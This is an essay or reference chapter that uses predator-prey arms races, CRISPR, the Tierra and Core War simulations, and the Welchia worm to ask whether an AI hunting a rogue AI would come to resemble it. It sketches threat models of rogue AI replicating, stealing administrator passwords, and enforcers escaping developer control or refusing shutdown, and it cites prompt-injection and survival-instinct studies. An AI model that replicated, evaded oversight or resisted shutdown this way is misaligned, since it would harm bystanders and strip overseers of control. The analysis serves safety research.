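A rogue lineage with ten thousand copies and a few dozen enforcers in pursuit would look like the second case. An individual copy might run for months without meeting an enforcer, so its descendants would change mainly in response to other problems, such as finding computing power. The enforcers would meet rogue copies every day. The conflict would therefore put more pressure on the enforcers than on the rogue copies, as the worry about convergence requires. A centrally trained enforcer doesn't reproduce, so this pressure would affect it only to the extent that its developer responded to its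 failures.

The second model follows two populations whose running speeds vary, with the faster animal winning each encounter. Selection on both sides is strongest when their average speeds are equal, because a small improvement in speed then changes the outcome of the most encounters. When one side pulls far ahead, selection weakens on both. If almost every attack succeeds, a slightly faster rabbit still dies, and the rabbits that leave the most young are the ones that no fox happened to find.

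In this model, both species often keep getting faster while the predators' success rate settles at a constant level. That level can be close to 100% when there are enough prey per predator, but it is never close to zero, because hungry predators are always under pressure to improve. McLean and colleagues left out the drawbacks of speed and held both populations at a fixed size, so the model can't predict where a real race would stop.

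### Lions, zebras, cheetahs and impala

For a long time, nobody knew with much confidence how evenly matched wild predators and prey were. In *Biomechanics of predator–prey arms race in lion, zebra, cheetah and impala*, Wilson, Hubel and colleagues (2018) compared lions with zebras and cheetahs with impala, a medium-sized antelope, in northern Botswana. They fitted nine lions, seven zebras, five cheetahs and seven impala with collars containing satellite positioning and motion sensors, and recorded more than 220,000 strides from the animals' own fast runs. They also took small samples from a large hind-leg muscle, froze them in the field and measured the power of single fibres in a British laboratory.

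The predators were better on every measure of performance in the table. Each figure is the predator's lead over its usual prey.

| Measure | Cheetah over impala | Lion over zebra |
|---|---|---|
| Muscle fibre power | 19% | 20% |
| Acceleration | 50% | 24% |
| Deceleration | 73% | 70% |
| Turning | 15% | 10% |

The gap in muscle power was statistically significant only between lions and zebras. The gap between cheetahs and impala was similar, but the researchers had fewer fibres from those two species, so they can't rule out chance.

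The best evidence of likeness comes from comparing two predator-prey pairs, cheetahs and impala with lions and zebras. Cheetahs outperform lions in speed, acceleration and turning, and impala outperform zebras in all three. The 98th percentile of running speed, which leaves out rare extremes, was 72 km/h for cheetahs and 50 km/h for lions, and 50 km/h for impala and 38 km/h for zebras. That is roughly what one would expect if each pair had been in an evolutionary race over the same traits and the race between cheetahs and impala had gone further.

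In the power of its muscle fibres, by contrast, a cheetah is much more like a lion than like the impala it chases. The more powerful fibres produced about 107 watts per kilogram in cheetahs and 108 in lions, but only 88 in both impala and zebras. Wilson and colleagues suggest that prey may have less powerful fibres partly because slower fibres use less energy, which helps animals that have to travel for food and water. Prey also run with a gut full of plants, while predators hunt on an empty stomach. These other needs keep predator and prey different, even though both rely on their muscles in a chase.

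The matched pairs have another possible explanation. Lions seldom catch impala in an open chase and take them mostly when an opportunity arises. If predators concentrate on prey they can catch, fast predators will end up paired with fast prey even if neither evolved in response to the other. Wilson and colleagues favour the arms race, but measurements of living animals can't distinguish it from this kind of sorting, and two pairs are a small sample.

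A simulation based on the researchers' measurements covered the last two strides of a hunt. The prey chose a direction and a change of speed, and the predator could respond only one stride later. The simulation measured how much of the area within the prey's reach the predator could also reach.

Running at top speed turned out to be a poor way to escape. An animal near its top speed can't accelerate further, so its path is easy to predict. A slower animal has more choices and can turn more sharply. The radius of a turn is the square of the speed divided by the sideways acceleration. If both animals accelerate sideways at 10 metres per second squared, an impala running at 10 metres per second has a turning radius of 10 metres, while a cheetah closing in at 14 metres per second has one of nearly 20.

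The pursuer therefore needs extra ability to keep up with moves it can't foresee. When the simulated predators had less than about 80% of their real athletic ability, their success rate fell toward a level at which they would starve. This supports part of the argument for giving hunters more freedom. A hunter that chases a rogue AI across other people's machines has to react to each move, so matching the rogue's speed may not be enough. But the result comes from a chase over open ground. A defender who can disconnect a whole section of a network can confine a rogue AI there without being faster than it.

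### Long legs came before the chase

Fossils suggest that predators' legs lengthened long after their prey's, though the two should have lengthened at about the same time if predators and prey made each other fast. Palaeontologists who compared the limb bones of extinct mammals found that hoofed animals had legs like those of modern runners by the middle of the Tertiary, the period that began when the dinosaurs died out and ended about 2.6 million years ago. Predators built for long chases appeared only near the end of that period, some 20 million years after their prey had grown long legs.

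The legs must have had another use. Longer legs reduce the energy an animal uses per kilometre, which would have helped grazing animals as the climate changed and food became more scattered. If this explanation is right, zebras inherited much of their speed from ancestors that had to walk a long way.

Earlier researchers had often treated fossil legs as evidence of an arms race. They used the ratio of the metatarsal, a long bone in the foot, to the femur, or thigh bone, because fast runners tend to have relatively long feet. Robert Bakker had shown in 1983 that this ratio rose with top speed in a sample of mostly large mammals. Garland (1993), in *Does metatarsal/femur ratio predict maximal running speed in cursorial mammals?*, tested the link in 49 species of carnivores and hoofed mammals, correcting for body size and shared ancestry.

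The ratio accounted for only about 12% of the variation in top speed. Among the 32 species most clearly built for running, it didn't predict speed at all, and leg length predicted it only weakly. Garland also notes that North American fossils don't support the idea that the relative leg lengths of carnivores and hoofed animals evolved together.

The same data show how differently two fast animals can be built. The ratio is 0.35 in lions but 0.78 in plains zebras, and 0.44 in cheetahs but 1.13 in impala. Yet carnivores and hoofed animals of similar size reach similar top speeds. Similarly, an enforcer and a rogue AI could take over a machine equally quickly with entirely different code, and an auditor who compared only their code would miss the resemblance.

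The North American pronghorn shows how easily people can mistake a plausible story for an arms race. It can run at about 100 km/h, far faster than any predator now living near it. Biologists explained this speed as an adaptation for escaping an extinct cat, *Miracinonyx trumani*, which they thought had hunted like a cheetah.

In *Elbow-joint morphology in the North American 'cheetah-like' cat Miracinonyx trumani* (2023), Figueirido, Pérez-Ramos and colleagues tested whether this extinct cat was built for fast pursuit. They scanned the elbow end of the upper foreleg bone in 26 specimens from 11 cat species. A cheetah's forelegs swing efficiently back and forth but can't twist well enough to grapple with prey. The extinct cat's elbow fell between a cheetah's and a puma's, and their statistical method grouped it with the pumas. It could probably still seize and hold its prey, and so was less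 specialised for fast pursuit than a cheetah.

Figueirido and colleagues had only one specimen of the extinct cat, so their work casts doubt on the arms race but doesn't disprove it. They suggest that the pronghorn's speed could be a by-product of using less energy to travel as grassland spread. A changing climate may thus have made prey animals faster whether or not anything was chasing them, just as better chips make AI systems faster.

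### Poison and resistance

Newts and the garter snakes that eat them provide better evidence that a conflict caused a change, but the change did not make the two animals alike. According to a text from McGill University, some newts make up for their slowness by carrying a nerve poison, tetrodotoxin, in their skin. Garter snakes have responded with genetic changes that let them tolerate it.

The poison blocks tiny channels that nerves and muscles use to carry signals. Resistant snakes have channels with a slightly different shape, so the poison sticks to them poorly. Edmund Brodie and colleagues reported in 2002 that the contest between newts and snakes has hotspots, where it is intense, and coldspots, where it is weak. It is hard to see how a change in climate would give snakes resistance to this particular poison where newts carry a lot of it.

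If one animal's poison becomes twice as strong and its rival's resistance doubles, the two have had an arms race but are no more alike than before. Many contests in computer security work this way, such as when one side invents a way to hide files and the other invents a way to scan for them. An enforcer could respond to a stealthier rogue AI by getting better at detection, without becoming stealthy itself.

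Becky Williams and colleagues found in 2004 that garter snakes can hold the poison in their livers for weeks after eating a newt, in amounts that could harm a bird that ate the snake. A resistant snake is therefore poisonous for a time, like its prey. It becomes poisonous by eating newts whose poison no longer hurts it, rather than by evolving the ability to make poison, so this likeness doesn't come from a race in a shared trait.

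### A model of effort and home advantage

We can't learn from animals what would happen if one side controlled the environment in which both compete. The following illustrative model, made for this reference, uses invented numbers and no data from real conflicts.

An enforcer puts effort *x* into a trait that helps it catch a rogue AI, and the rogue puts effort *y* into a trait that helps it escape. The enforcer also has a home advantage *h*, such as the power to cut off machines or the use of whole data centres while the rogue has to gather scattered devices. The probability of a catch is

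P = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + h − y))

The chance is one half when x + h equals y. It rises with the enforcer's effort and falls with the rogue's.

A catch brings the enforcer's side a gain of Ve and the rogue a loss of Vr. Each added unit of effort carries a larger penalty than the last, and the total penalty is c·x²/2 for the enforcer and c·y²/2 for the rogue. The enforcer chooses its effort *x* to maximize Ve·P − c·x²/2, and the rogue chooses its effort *y* to maximize −Vr·P − c·y²/2.

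Each side should add effort until the next bit costs as much as it gains. One more unit of effort changes the probability at a rate of P(1 − P), so the two conditions are:

- for the enforcer, Ve·P(1 − P) = c·x
- for the rogue, Vr·P(1 − P) = c·y

Dividing the first by the second gives x/y = Ve/Vr. The side with twice as much at stake makes twice the effort, and home advantage has no influence on the ratio. With c = 1, the model gives these results:

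| Case | Ve | Vr | h | Enforcer's effort x | Rogue's effort y | Chance of a catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal stakes | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Rogue has more at stake | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0.55 | 2.18 | 0.16 |
| Equal stakes, strong home advantage | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Rogue has more at stake, modest home advantage | 4 | 16 | 1.5 | 0.81 | 3.24 | 0.28 |

With equal stakes and no home advantage, the two sides make the same effort. If *x* and *y* are the same trait, such as speed, the two sides converge in that trait. This is also wasteful, because if both stakes were 4 instead of 8, both efforts would fall from 2 to 1 and the chance of a catch would still be one half.

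When the rogue has four times as much at stake, it makes four times the effort. This is the life-dinner principle again. The enforcer doesn't become like the rogue, but it catches the rogue only 16% of the time, so its operators would hardly call this a success and may not accept it for long. If repeated failures frighten a government that operates the enforcer into valuing a catch at 16 instead of 4, the stakes become equal. In this model, the government will then push the enforcer's effort up toward the rogue's, making the two more alike.

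A strong home advantage produces the most hopeful result. The two efforts are again equal, but each is less than a fifth of what it was without the advantage, and the enforcer makes a catch 95% of the time. The sides are alike mainly in how little effort they make. The ratio between their efforts is the same as in the first case, so an auditor who looked only at the ratio would miss the drop in effort. An enforcer at 0.36 might keep nearly all its restraints, while one at 2 might have given up several.

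The last row shows that home advantage can also intensify a race. The enforcer starts well behind, and a modest advantage brings the contest closer to even. Extra effort then matters more to both sides, and both increase it by nearly half. McLean and colleagues likewise found that selection on their running animals was strongest when the two species were evenly matched. Defenders who can patch only some of their machines might therefore see the fight intensify before it gets easier.

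The model represents a restraint on the enforcer as a higher cost of effort. If the enforcer must get a lawyer's approval for each step, its cost ce is larger than the rogue's cost cr, and the ratio of their efforts becomes (Ve/ce)/(Vr/cr). The restraint keeps the enforcer less like the rogue but, all else equal, makes it less likely to win. Adding enough home advantage can make up for the lost catches without removing the restraint.

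The model has a serious limit: it compares how much effort rivals invest but ignores what they invest it in. It would score a newt that invests 2 in poison and a snake that invests 2 in resistance as perfectly matched, even though equal effort makes rivals alike only when they put it into the same thing. The model also treats the home advantage as fixed, although a capable rogue AI would probably attack that advantage, for example by stealing the passwords that administrators use to disconnect machines.

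### Defences that began as parasites

Some of the closest likenesses between biological rivals arise when one takes over the other's equipment. Many bacteria defend themselves against viruses with a system called CRISPR. A bacterium that survives an infection can store a short piece of the virus's DNA, called a spacer, in its own chromosome. It later copies the spacer into RNA, a related molecule, and if the same virus returns, these copies guide an enzyme to cut the matching DNA.

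The machinery that stores the spacers appears to descend from parasitic DNA. Mobile DNA can move or copy itself within a genome, and it often harms the cell as it spreads. One family, the casposons, inserts itself into a chromosome with an enzyme closely related to Cas1, which inserts new spacers in CRISPR. A 2020 review by Eugene Koonin and colleagues traced the storage machinery to an ancient casposon whose enzyme cells came to use.

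Cells and their parasites have repeatedly acquired the same components from each other, so biologists have called these components "guns for hire". Some of CRISPR's cutting enzymes descend from proteins in mobile DNA, as does the enzyme that lets humans and other vertebrates shuffle pieces of genes to make a vast range of antibodies. In the other direction, some mobile elements have acquired parts of CRISPR systems and use them to find places to insert themselves.

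A tool can pass between rivals this easily when both need the same job done. A parasite that inserts itself into a chromosome and a cell that stores a piece of viral DNA both have to cut DNA and join the ends. The newt's poison is less versatile. Much of the software that enforcers and rogue AI would use is more like the enzyme, because a program that finds unpatched machines works equally well for infecting them or warning their owners.

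In 2013, Kimberley Seed and colleagues found a working CRISPR system in an attacker, a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) that preys on the cholera bacterium. Some cholera bacteria carry a stretch of DNA that stops the phage from multiplying. The phage's CRISPR system has spacers that match this stretch, so when the phage infects a protected bacterium, it cuts up this DNA and then multiplies.

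The team also tested phages whose spacers did not match the defence. Most failed to multiply in protected bacteria, but a few succeeded after picking up new spacers from the defensive DNA. The phage had acquired the immune system's memory as well as its cutting enzyme, and could use both to adapt.

The protective stretch of DNA resembles a kind of mobile element that lives off phages. So a parasite of the virus protects the bacterium, and the virus attacks that parasite with a bacterial immune system partly built from another parasite, which means an observer could not tell from the parts alone who was defending whom.

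### What keeps a captured weapon on one side

The casposon's enzyme keeps working for the cell mainly because of how its gene is copied. Once the gene sits in the chromosome and can no longer move by itself, it passes to the next generation only if the cell survives and divides. A variant that harms its cell therefore tends to disappear with that cell.

Genes that can still move between cells are less dependable. Many bacteria carry plasmids, small rings of DNA that can move this way, and some plasmids contain genes for a long-lasting poison and a short-lived antidote. A daughter cell that doesn't inherit the plasmid soon runs out of antidote and dies. The plasmid therefore stays in the population whether or not it does the bacteria any good. If an enforcer became so entangled with a network that removing it would bring the network down, its operators would likewise keep it running even if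 it no longer helped them.

A defense taken from a rival must also not harm its new owner. CRISPR recognizes a virus by matching its DNA to a copy, called a spacer, stored in the bacterium's own DNA, so the enzyme could cut the stored copy too. Many CRISPR systems prevent this by cutting only when the target is next to a short sequence that the virus has and the stored copy lacks. When this check fails, or when the bacterium stores a piece of its own DNA by mistake, the enzyme can cut the chromosome and kill the bacterium.

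Bacteria often lose their CRISPR systems, partly because of the risk of such accidents, and fewer than half of the species biologists have examined carry one. Natural selection preserves these systems only where they do more good than harm. This requires no outside review, because a cell dies if its CRISPR system attacks the wrong target.

An enforcer that uses a rogue AI's tools lacks this automatic correction in both respects. If it can copy itself to new machines without its developer, its copies can outlast the network they were meant to protect, just as a gene that can still move between hosts can outlast its host. And when it wrongly shuts down a clinic's server, the damage falls on the clinic, while the enforcer keeps running. The people who deploy it would have to provide the correction that selection provides for the bacterium, by keeping control over whether it is copied and committing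 to pay for the machines it wrongly disables.

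## Programs that evolve against each other in Tierra and Core War

Researchers who evolve computer programs can save each generation and see what changed, while biologists have to reconstruct how cells came to use their parasites' enzymes long ago. The biologist Thomas Ray did this with Tierra, a simulated computer whose programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, Ray (1991) gave safety as the most urgent reason for simulating the computer. Programs evolving in a real computer's own code might become viruses or worms that were hard to eradicate because they kept changing.

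### How Tierra works

Ray started each run with one 80-instruction program, called the ancestor, in a memory with room for 60,000 instructions. The ancestor finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves that much free memory and copies itself there one instruction at a time. Each copy then gets its own simulated processor, and the processors take short turns running.

About 375 copies fill 80% of the memory. From then on, a routine called the reaper removes programs to make room, starting with those that are old or make many errors. Tierra also makes random copying mistakes, changing about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. If a mistake helps a program copy itself faster, that program leaves more descendants.

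A program in Tierra can't write to another program's memory, but it can read and run another program's instructions. It locates instructions by searching for short patterns instead of using exact addresses. If the program doesn't contain the pattern, the search can find a match in a neighbouring program.

### Parasites, and hosts that captured them

One changed bit is enough to produce a parasite. The ancestor marks its copying routine with the pattern 1100 and its end with 1110. If a mutation turns the first pattern into the second, the program measures its length as 45 instructions instead of 80, so its offspring lack the copying routine. These offspring can't reproduce alone, but if one is near a complete program, its search for a copying routine finds the neighbour's, and its processor runs that routine to copy the parasite. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions,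 which took Ray's laptop less than an hour.

These parasites harmed their hosts only by competing with them for space and time. When parasites became too common, many of them were too far from a host to reproduce, so their numbers fell and the hosts recovered.

Some hosts evolved resistance to parasites. In certain runs, hosts of 79 instructions dominated for long periods while parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. Eventually a parasite of 51 instructions got past the resistance, though 14 others of the same length could not. This arms race, like the one between newts and snakes, didn't make the two sides alike.

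Other hosts evolved a counterattack, and Ray called them hyper-parasites. One of them differed from the ancestor in 19 instructions. When a parasite's processor enters this program's copying routine, it continues into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the parasite. There the hyper-parasite measures itself again and replaces the parasite's location and length with its own. From then on, the parasite's processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite. Ray (1996) later described the hyper-parasite as able to produce two offspring at once, one with its own processor and one with the captured processor.

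In Tierra, some descendants of the host programs became hyper-parasites, which exploited the parasites and went further than the parasites had. A parasite runs its host's instructions but leaves the host's processor alone, whereas a hyper-parasite takes over the parasite's processor.

The conflict also seems to have caused the change. Measuring itself after every copy takes a program extra time and would gain it little if no parasite's processor ever ran its code. But unlike the parasites, the hyper-parasites kept a complete copying routine and could still reproduce alone.

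An enforcer could do something similar by leaving a decoy server for a rogue AI to enter, then following the connection back and taking over the machines the rogue was running on. But many of those machines would belong to other people, whereas a processor captured in Tierra had belonged to the parasite.

### After the parasites were gone

After the hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, the programs didn't go back to living like the ancestor. The survivors were close relatives, and some evolved into what Ray called social hyper-parasites, which could reproduce only in groups. At one step of its cycle, each program sent its processor into the end of the neighbour above it, which passed the processor back. This let the programs shrink to 61 instructions, 24% shorter than the ancestor.

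It also created a new weakness. Cheaters only 27 instructions long settled between the neighbours and captured passing processors. Ray told the University of Delaware's Messenger that the programs kept finding ways to exploit each other. By the time the cheaters arrived, the original threat had disappeared, and the methods that had defeated it had become part of the population's normal behaviour.

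Another of Ray's experiments shows that removing parasites can also affect other programs. He put hosts of 20 different lengths together with mutation switched off. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest kinds remained. When he added one kind of parasite and ran the community for 35 million instructions, 16 kinds remained, including the parasite. The parasite had apparently kept the strongest competitors from crowding out the rest. An enforcer that removed it might therefore have indirectly harmed other programs.

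Ray also discussed a warning from Peter Cariani, who studied how devices can develop new functions. A device that evolves its own standard of success might not be useful to people, because its standard could diverge from theirs. Tierra's programs evolved this way, since nobody scored them and whatever got copied stayed. Hendrycks's fitness convergence, in which survivors come to value only their own spread, would also need systems to evolve without a standard imposed from outside.

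### The rules of Core War

A. K. Dewdney and D. G. Jones created Core War in 1984. Players write programs called warriors and cannot intervene once the fight starts. The usual battlefield is a ring of 8,000 memory cells, each holding one instruction. The warriors start at random places and take turns executing one instruction.

Unlike Tierra, Core War lets a program overwrite anything, including its opponent and itself. An instruction called DAT stops any process that tries to execute it, so a simple attack is to scatter DATs around the ring. A warrior can also start extra processes, known as threads. These share its turns and so add no processor time, but they keep the warrior alive until every process has stopped. The last warrior running wins, and if time runs out first, the match is a tie.

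Three common strategies in Core War behave roughly like rock, paper and scissors. Replicators fill the memory with copies of themselves and tend to outlast bombers, which attack at regular intervals without looking for the enemy. Scanners search for an enemy before attacking and do well against replicators. Bombers do well against scanners, which tend to be larger and more fragile.

A warrior can turn into its opponent during a match. The simplest warrior, Imp, is a single instruction that copies itself into the next memory cell. If Imp reaches a small bomber called Dwarf, it will probably overwrite part of Dwarf's code. Dwarf's process then executes Imp's instruction, leaving two Imps moving through the circular memory. If a rogue AI overwrote an enforcer in the same way, an auditor would find two identical programs, but the enforcer would have been defeated rather than gradually changed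 by the conflict.

### Digital Red Queen

People wrote most Core War programs by hand until researchers began to evolve them. In *Digital Red Queen*, researchers from MIT and the Japanese company Sakana AI had a language model write the programs (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi et al., 2026). They named their method after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run just to stay in the same place.

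The method begins with one warrior. In the first round, the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, repeatedly writes and modifies programs to find one that beats that warrior. In the second round, it looks for a program that does well against both the original warrior and the first winner, and each later round adds another winner to the opponents. The search groups candidates by how many threads they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. This preserves unusual programs that might lead to better ones.

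A program's score depends only on who is still running. In a battle with N warriors and T time steps, the warriors still alive at each step share N/T points equally:

Score of warrior i = Σₜ (N/T) · Aᵢ(t) / Σⱼ Aⱼ(t)

Aᵢ(t) is 1 if warrior i is alive at step t and 0 otherwise. If two warriors both survive to the end, each gets 1 point. If one kills the other halfway through, the winner gets 1.5 and the loser 0.5. Killing raises a warrior's score only because it leaves fewer warriors to share the points.

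Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of search against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 283 of them, or 96.3%, the search found a program that won or tied. But each of these programs could, on average, beat or tie only 27.9% of the human-written warriors. An enforcer trained against one rogue AI might similarly fail against the next.

The main experiment used 96 runs, each starting from a different human-written warrior. The researchers report 1,920 grids of sorted programs from the full version, which works out to 20 rounds per run. They measured a program's generality as the share of 317 human-written warriors it beat or tied without training against them. Average generality rose over the rounds. One of the strongest programs they describe beat 80.1% of these warriors and beat or tied 84.5%.

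The team also varied how many earlier winners each new program had to face. When that number rose from one to ten, rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, fell by 77%. Dawkins and Krebs had listed endless cycling as one possible outcome of an arms race. Developers who keep testing an enforcer against old opponents may avoid some of this cycling.

### What converged between runs

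Programs from separate runs became more alike in behaviour, but their code did not. To compare behaviour, Kumar and colleagues listed each program's scores against all the human-written warriors, and the lists from different runs varied less as the rounds went on. To compare code, they used another language model to turn each program's text into a list of numbers, and the variation between those lists stayed about the same.

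The convergence in behaviour was weak. It didn't appear in every run, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs. Their fitted curve suggests that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

Some of the similarity may also arise because the programs win more often. Two programs that each beat 30% of their opponents can have different results against up to 60% of them, if no opponent loses to both, while two that each beat 85% can differ on at most 30%. Programs that beat almost every opponent will therefore have similar results even if they win in different ways.

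The best Core War programs usually ran many threads, because an opponent had to stop every one of them. One program combined replication with bombing. These programs needed spare threads because nobody would restart them. An enforcer has less need to spread for its own protection, because its operators can restart it from a clean copy. The Core War results therefore may not mean that every successful fighter comes to behave like a replicator.

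The experiment also can't show whether opponents grow alike, because every new program fought earlier winners from its own run, and those winners no longer changed. Sakana AI's summary of the work, *Digital Red Queen*, leaves the study of programs that evolve at the same time to future research. The result is more like ten countries separately training enforcers that turn out to perform similarly, though the enforcers could still be quite unlike the rogue AI they were fighting.

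In Tierra, hosts and parasites evolve together, but neither has a purpose beyond reproduction that it could lose. In Core War, every other program is an enemy, so there are no bystanders whose harm a program could come to tolerate. Both systems show that conflict can produce unplanned exploitation. To test whether conflict can also make a protector behave like an intruder, researchers would need to give one side something to protect.

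### A direct experiment

A test could use a simulated network with three kinds of program. Attackers would copy themselves and pass on their modifications. Bystanders would do useful work, such as answering requests. A defender would have to remove the attackers without entering bystanders' machines, using their processors or hiding from their owners, unless it had permission.

To test whether a defender would give up a restraint that made it win less often, an experiment must let the defender break these rules. Tierra's ban on writing to other programs' memory was part of the simulated computer, so no program could evolve a way to ignore it. The parasites and hyper-parasites instead exploited the fact that they could run other programs' code. An experiment with equally firm rules could show only whether a defender finds gaps like this one.

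The researchers would also need to freeze each side in turn to see what effect the conflict itself has. *CoDeL* (2026) did this with attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Which side changed | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

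The defender learned to beat a fixed set of attacks almost completely within three rounds, after which it had little left to learn from them. *CoDeL* also found that the attacker turned to covert attacks because of one term in its reward, called latency. Stealth can thus come from the scoring, and if a defender rewarded for going unnoticed began to hide, the cause would be that reward rather than the attacker.

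Another control would be a similar defender that keeps learning but never meets an attacker. Suppose the hunting defender goes from taking 10% of its important actions without approval to taking 50%, while the other defender goes from 10% to 25%. The conflict would then account for about 25 percentage points of the hunting defender's 40-point rise. The experimenters could make the same comparison for stealth, seized resources and bystanders harmed.

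They would also have to decide how much harm to a bystander should count against the defender. In an invented example, a careless defender removes ten attackers and shuts down four bystanders, while a careful one removes seven attackers and harms nobody. Let each attacker removed earn *v* points and each bystander shut down lose λ points. The careless defender scores higher when

10v − 4λ > 7v, or λ < 0.75v

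If *v* is 1, a penalty of 1 point per bystander is enough to favour the careful defender. But if each attacker left alone becomes two before the next round, the experimenters might set *v* at 2. The penalty would then have to exceed 1.5, and a 1-point penalty would favour the careless defender. The experiment should therefore vary how fast the attackers copy themselves and record when the defender's behaviour changes.

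Among recent studies, *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) comes closest to measuring this trade-off. Researchers ran 134 simulated attacks against automated defenders, some with simulated users on the network, and scored both the damage from the attack and the loss of service when a defender disabled machines. A defender called Vejde suffered the least damage but caused the greatest loss of service. A more conservative version, designed for unreliable signals, scored best overall because it disabled fewer machines. The defenders had no memory and always reacted to the same input in the same way, so the study couldn't show whether fighting would make them less careful.

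*The MAL Simulator* (2026) compared similar defenders with perfect alarms and with 1% false alarms and 1% missed attacks. Every defender did significantly worse with the errors. The conservative version of Vejde did worse than the others with perfect alarms but best with the errors. A careless defender may therefore look good only because an experiment gave it unrealistically reliable alarms.

*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) also tested whether defenders that change during a conflict begin to harm innocent users. The study updated an attacking and a defending language model in turn over 12 rounds. At every check, the updated defenders refused at most one more of 56 harmless requests than the original had. This is mildly reassuring, but each update involved only about 12 training steps, and a model that can only refuse requests has few ways to behave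 like an intruder.

None of these studies combined a replicating attacker, bystanders and a defender that could learn to break its restraints, or tested whether a defender's purpose had changed. To test that, researchers could borrow from *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), which placed language-model agents in a simulated world without telling them to survive. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and reproducing required 150. Agents that ran out died. *The Energy Society* (2026) used a similar setting, where generating text used up the budget that kept agents running, and found that agents competing with one another sometimes gave self-serving recommendations.

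Experimenters could give a defender a limited energy supply in the same way and order it to protect the bystanders, without telling it to preserve itself. Once the last attacker was gone, they would order it to shut down and return every processor it had taken. They should also give some defenders this order before the conflict begins, because a defender that refuses then can't have learned to refuse by fighting.

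## Worms released to remove other worms

People have already run a rough version of this experiment on real networks, without controls and mostly without permission. In the early 1970s Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper, a program that moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and displayed a taunting message. His colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote Reaper, which moved through the same network and deleted Creeper. Neither program did much harm, but Reaper had to be able to move between computers as Creeper did in order to catch it. Later programmers released programs that hunted other programs onto strangers' computers.

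### Welchia against Blaster

A worm is a program that copies itself across a network without anyone's help. The Blaster worm began spreading in the week of 11 August 2003 through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had released a patch in mid-July. Another worm, Welchia, also called Nachi, appeared a week later. According to Naraine (2003), in *‘Friendly’ Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, it entered computers through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. It also searched for more machines to infect. RAND's digital vermin would spread in much the same way.

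Welchia was programmed to remove itself once a computer's clock reached 2004, ITBusiness.ca's *Fear of a white hat* reported. Blaster had no such restraint. Welchia's author, who remains unknown, put a message to a wife and child in the code but never publicly defended the release.

Welchia was also better equipped to spread than Blaster, the worm it targeted. Neel Mehta, a researcher at Internet Security Systems, told ITBusiness.ca that Welchia had a second way into computers, was better at getting past firewalls, and used 300 connections to look for new computers to infect, compared with Blaster's 20. On a company network with 100 infected computers, that would mean 30,000 simultaneous connections instead of 2,000. Mehta thought the same code could have caused widespread chaos if it had carried something destructive.

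The searching alone caused outages. Nextgov/FCW's *Attack of the worms* (2003) reports that most US federal agencies avoided serious disruption from Blaster, but Welchia knocked some of them off the internet a week later. The Department of Veterans Affairs had managed Blaster without difficulty, but its network couldn't handle Welchia's traffic. The network shared by the Navy and Marine Corps had the first serious shutdown in its short history. Its staff director, Captain Chris Christopher, called it "an unintentional denial-of-service attack".

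Some victims, including the Navy, gained little from Welchia. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Navy staff had been testing Microsoft's patch and were about to install it the same week that Welchia brought web services on 50,000 computers nearly to a standstill. At most, the worm installed the patch a few days early, without the testing. The computer scientist Nicholas Weaver (2003), citing a report that three quarters of the network had been unusable, wrote to a security mailing list that the incident should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

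Air Canada's computers also slowed to a crawl. *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs* (Poulsen, 2003) reports that Welchia infected cash machines at two financial institutions, the first confirmed case of malicious code getting into such machines. They began scanning for other targets, and the banks' detection systems picked up the unusual traffic and disconnected the machines. Technicians cleaned many of them the same day. Because the banks controlled the network, they could contain a worm that was supposed to be helping.

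### Which worm did more harm?

Blaster infected far more computers than early observers realised. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) puts the number at 100,000 or more and the damage in the millions of dollars. According to TechSpot, Microsoft counted at least 8 million infected computers, based on those that contacted its update service. These estimates differ so much that any figure for harm per infected computer would be nearly meaningless.

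The experience of single organisations is more informative. Veterans Affairs and the Navy faced both worms within about a week and did worse against Welchia, even though they had a week longer to install Microsoft's patch. Vincent Weafer of the security company Symantec told Naraine that Welchia was "even more problematic" than Blaster because of how it spread, and that it was keeping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. However, these reports come from places that Welchia hit hard, and no news stories covered the home computers it repaired without disruption.

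Those repairs are the best argument for Welchia. Even the Internal Revenue Service, which had automated tools for installing patches, hadn't finished when Welchia arrived, so the worm must have reached many machines that their owners would have left unpatched for months. John Aycock, a computer scientist at the University of Calgary, saw some appeal in the idea. He preferred the term "benevolent malicious software" to talk of vigilantes, because Welchia's author was trying to fix a problem, not punish anyone. But he objected that computer users had never signed up for a repair service or agreed to let a stranger in.

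Welchia also failed to eradicate Blaster. More than two years later, Microsoft's removal tool was still deleting 500 to 800 copies of Blaster a day, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. Welchia's expiry date may have contributed, since it removed Welchia while Blaster remained active. But the remaining copies seem to have been mostly on home computers that nobody had ever updated, and a Welchia that generated more traffic or ran longer would have disrupted more networks while searching for them.

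A second version of Welchia appeared in early 2004. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* reports that it had four ways into a computer, where the original had two, and that it also deleted files left by another worm, MyDoom. These changes are roughly what one would expect of a hunter in an arms race. But eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message* reported that this version also carried a political message, so somebody was using access to a great many computers for something unrelated to removing worms. This was a small step away from the original purpose, and a different person may have taken it, because anyone with a copy of Welchia could study and modify it.

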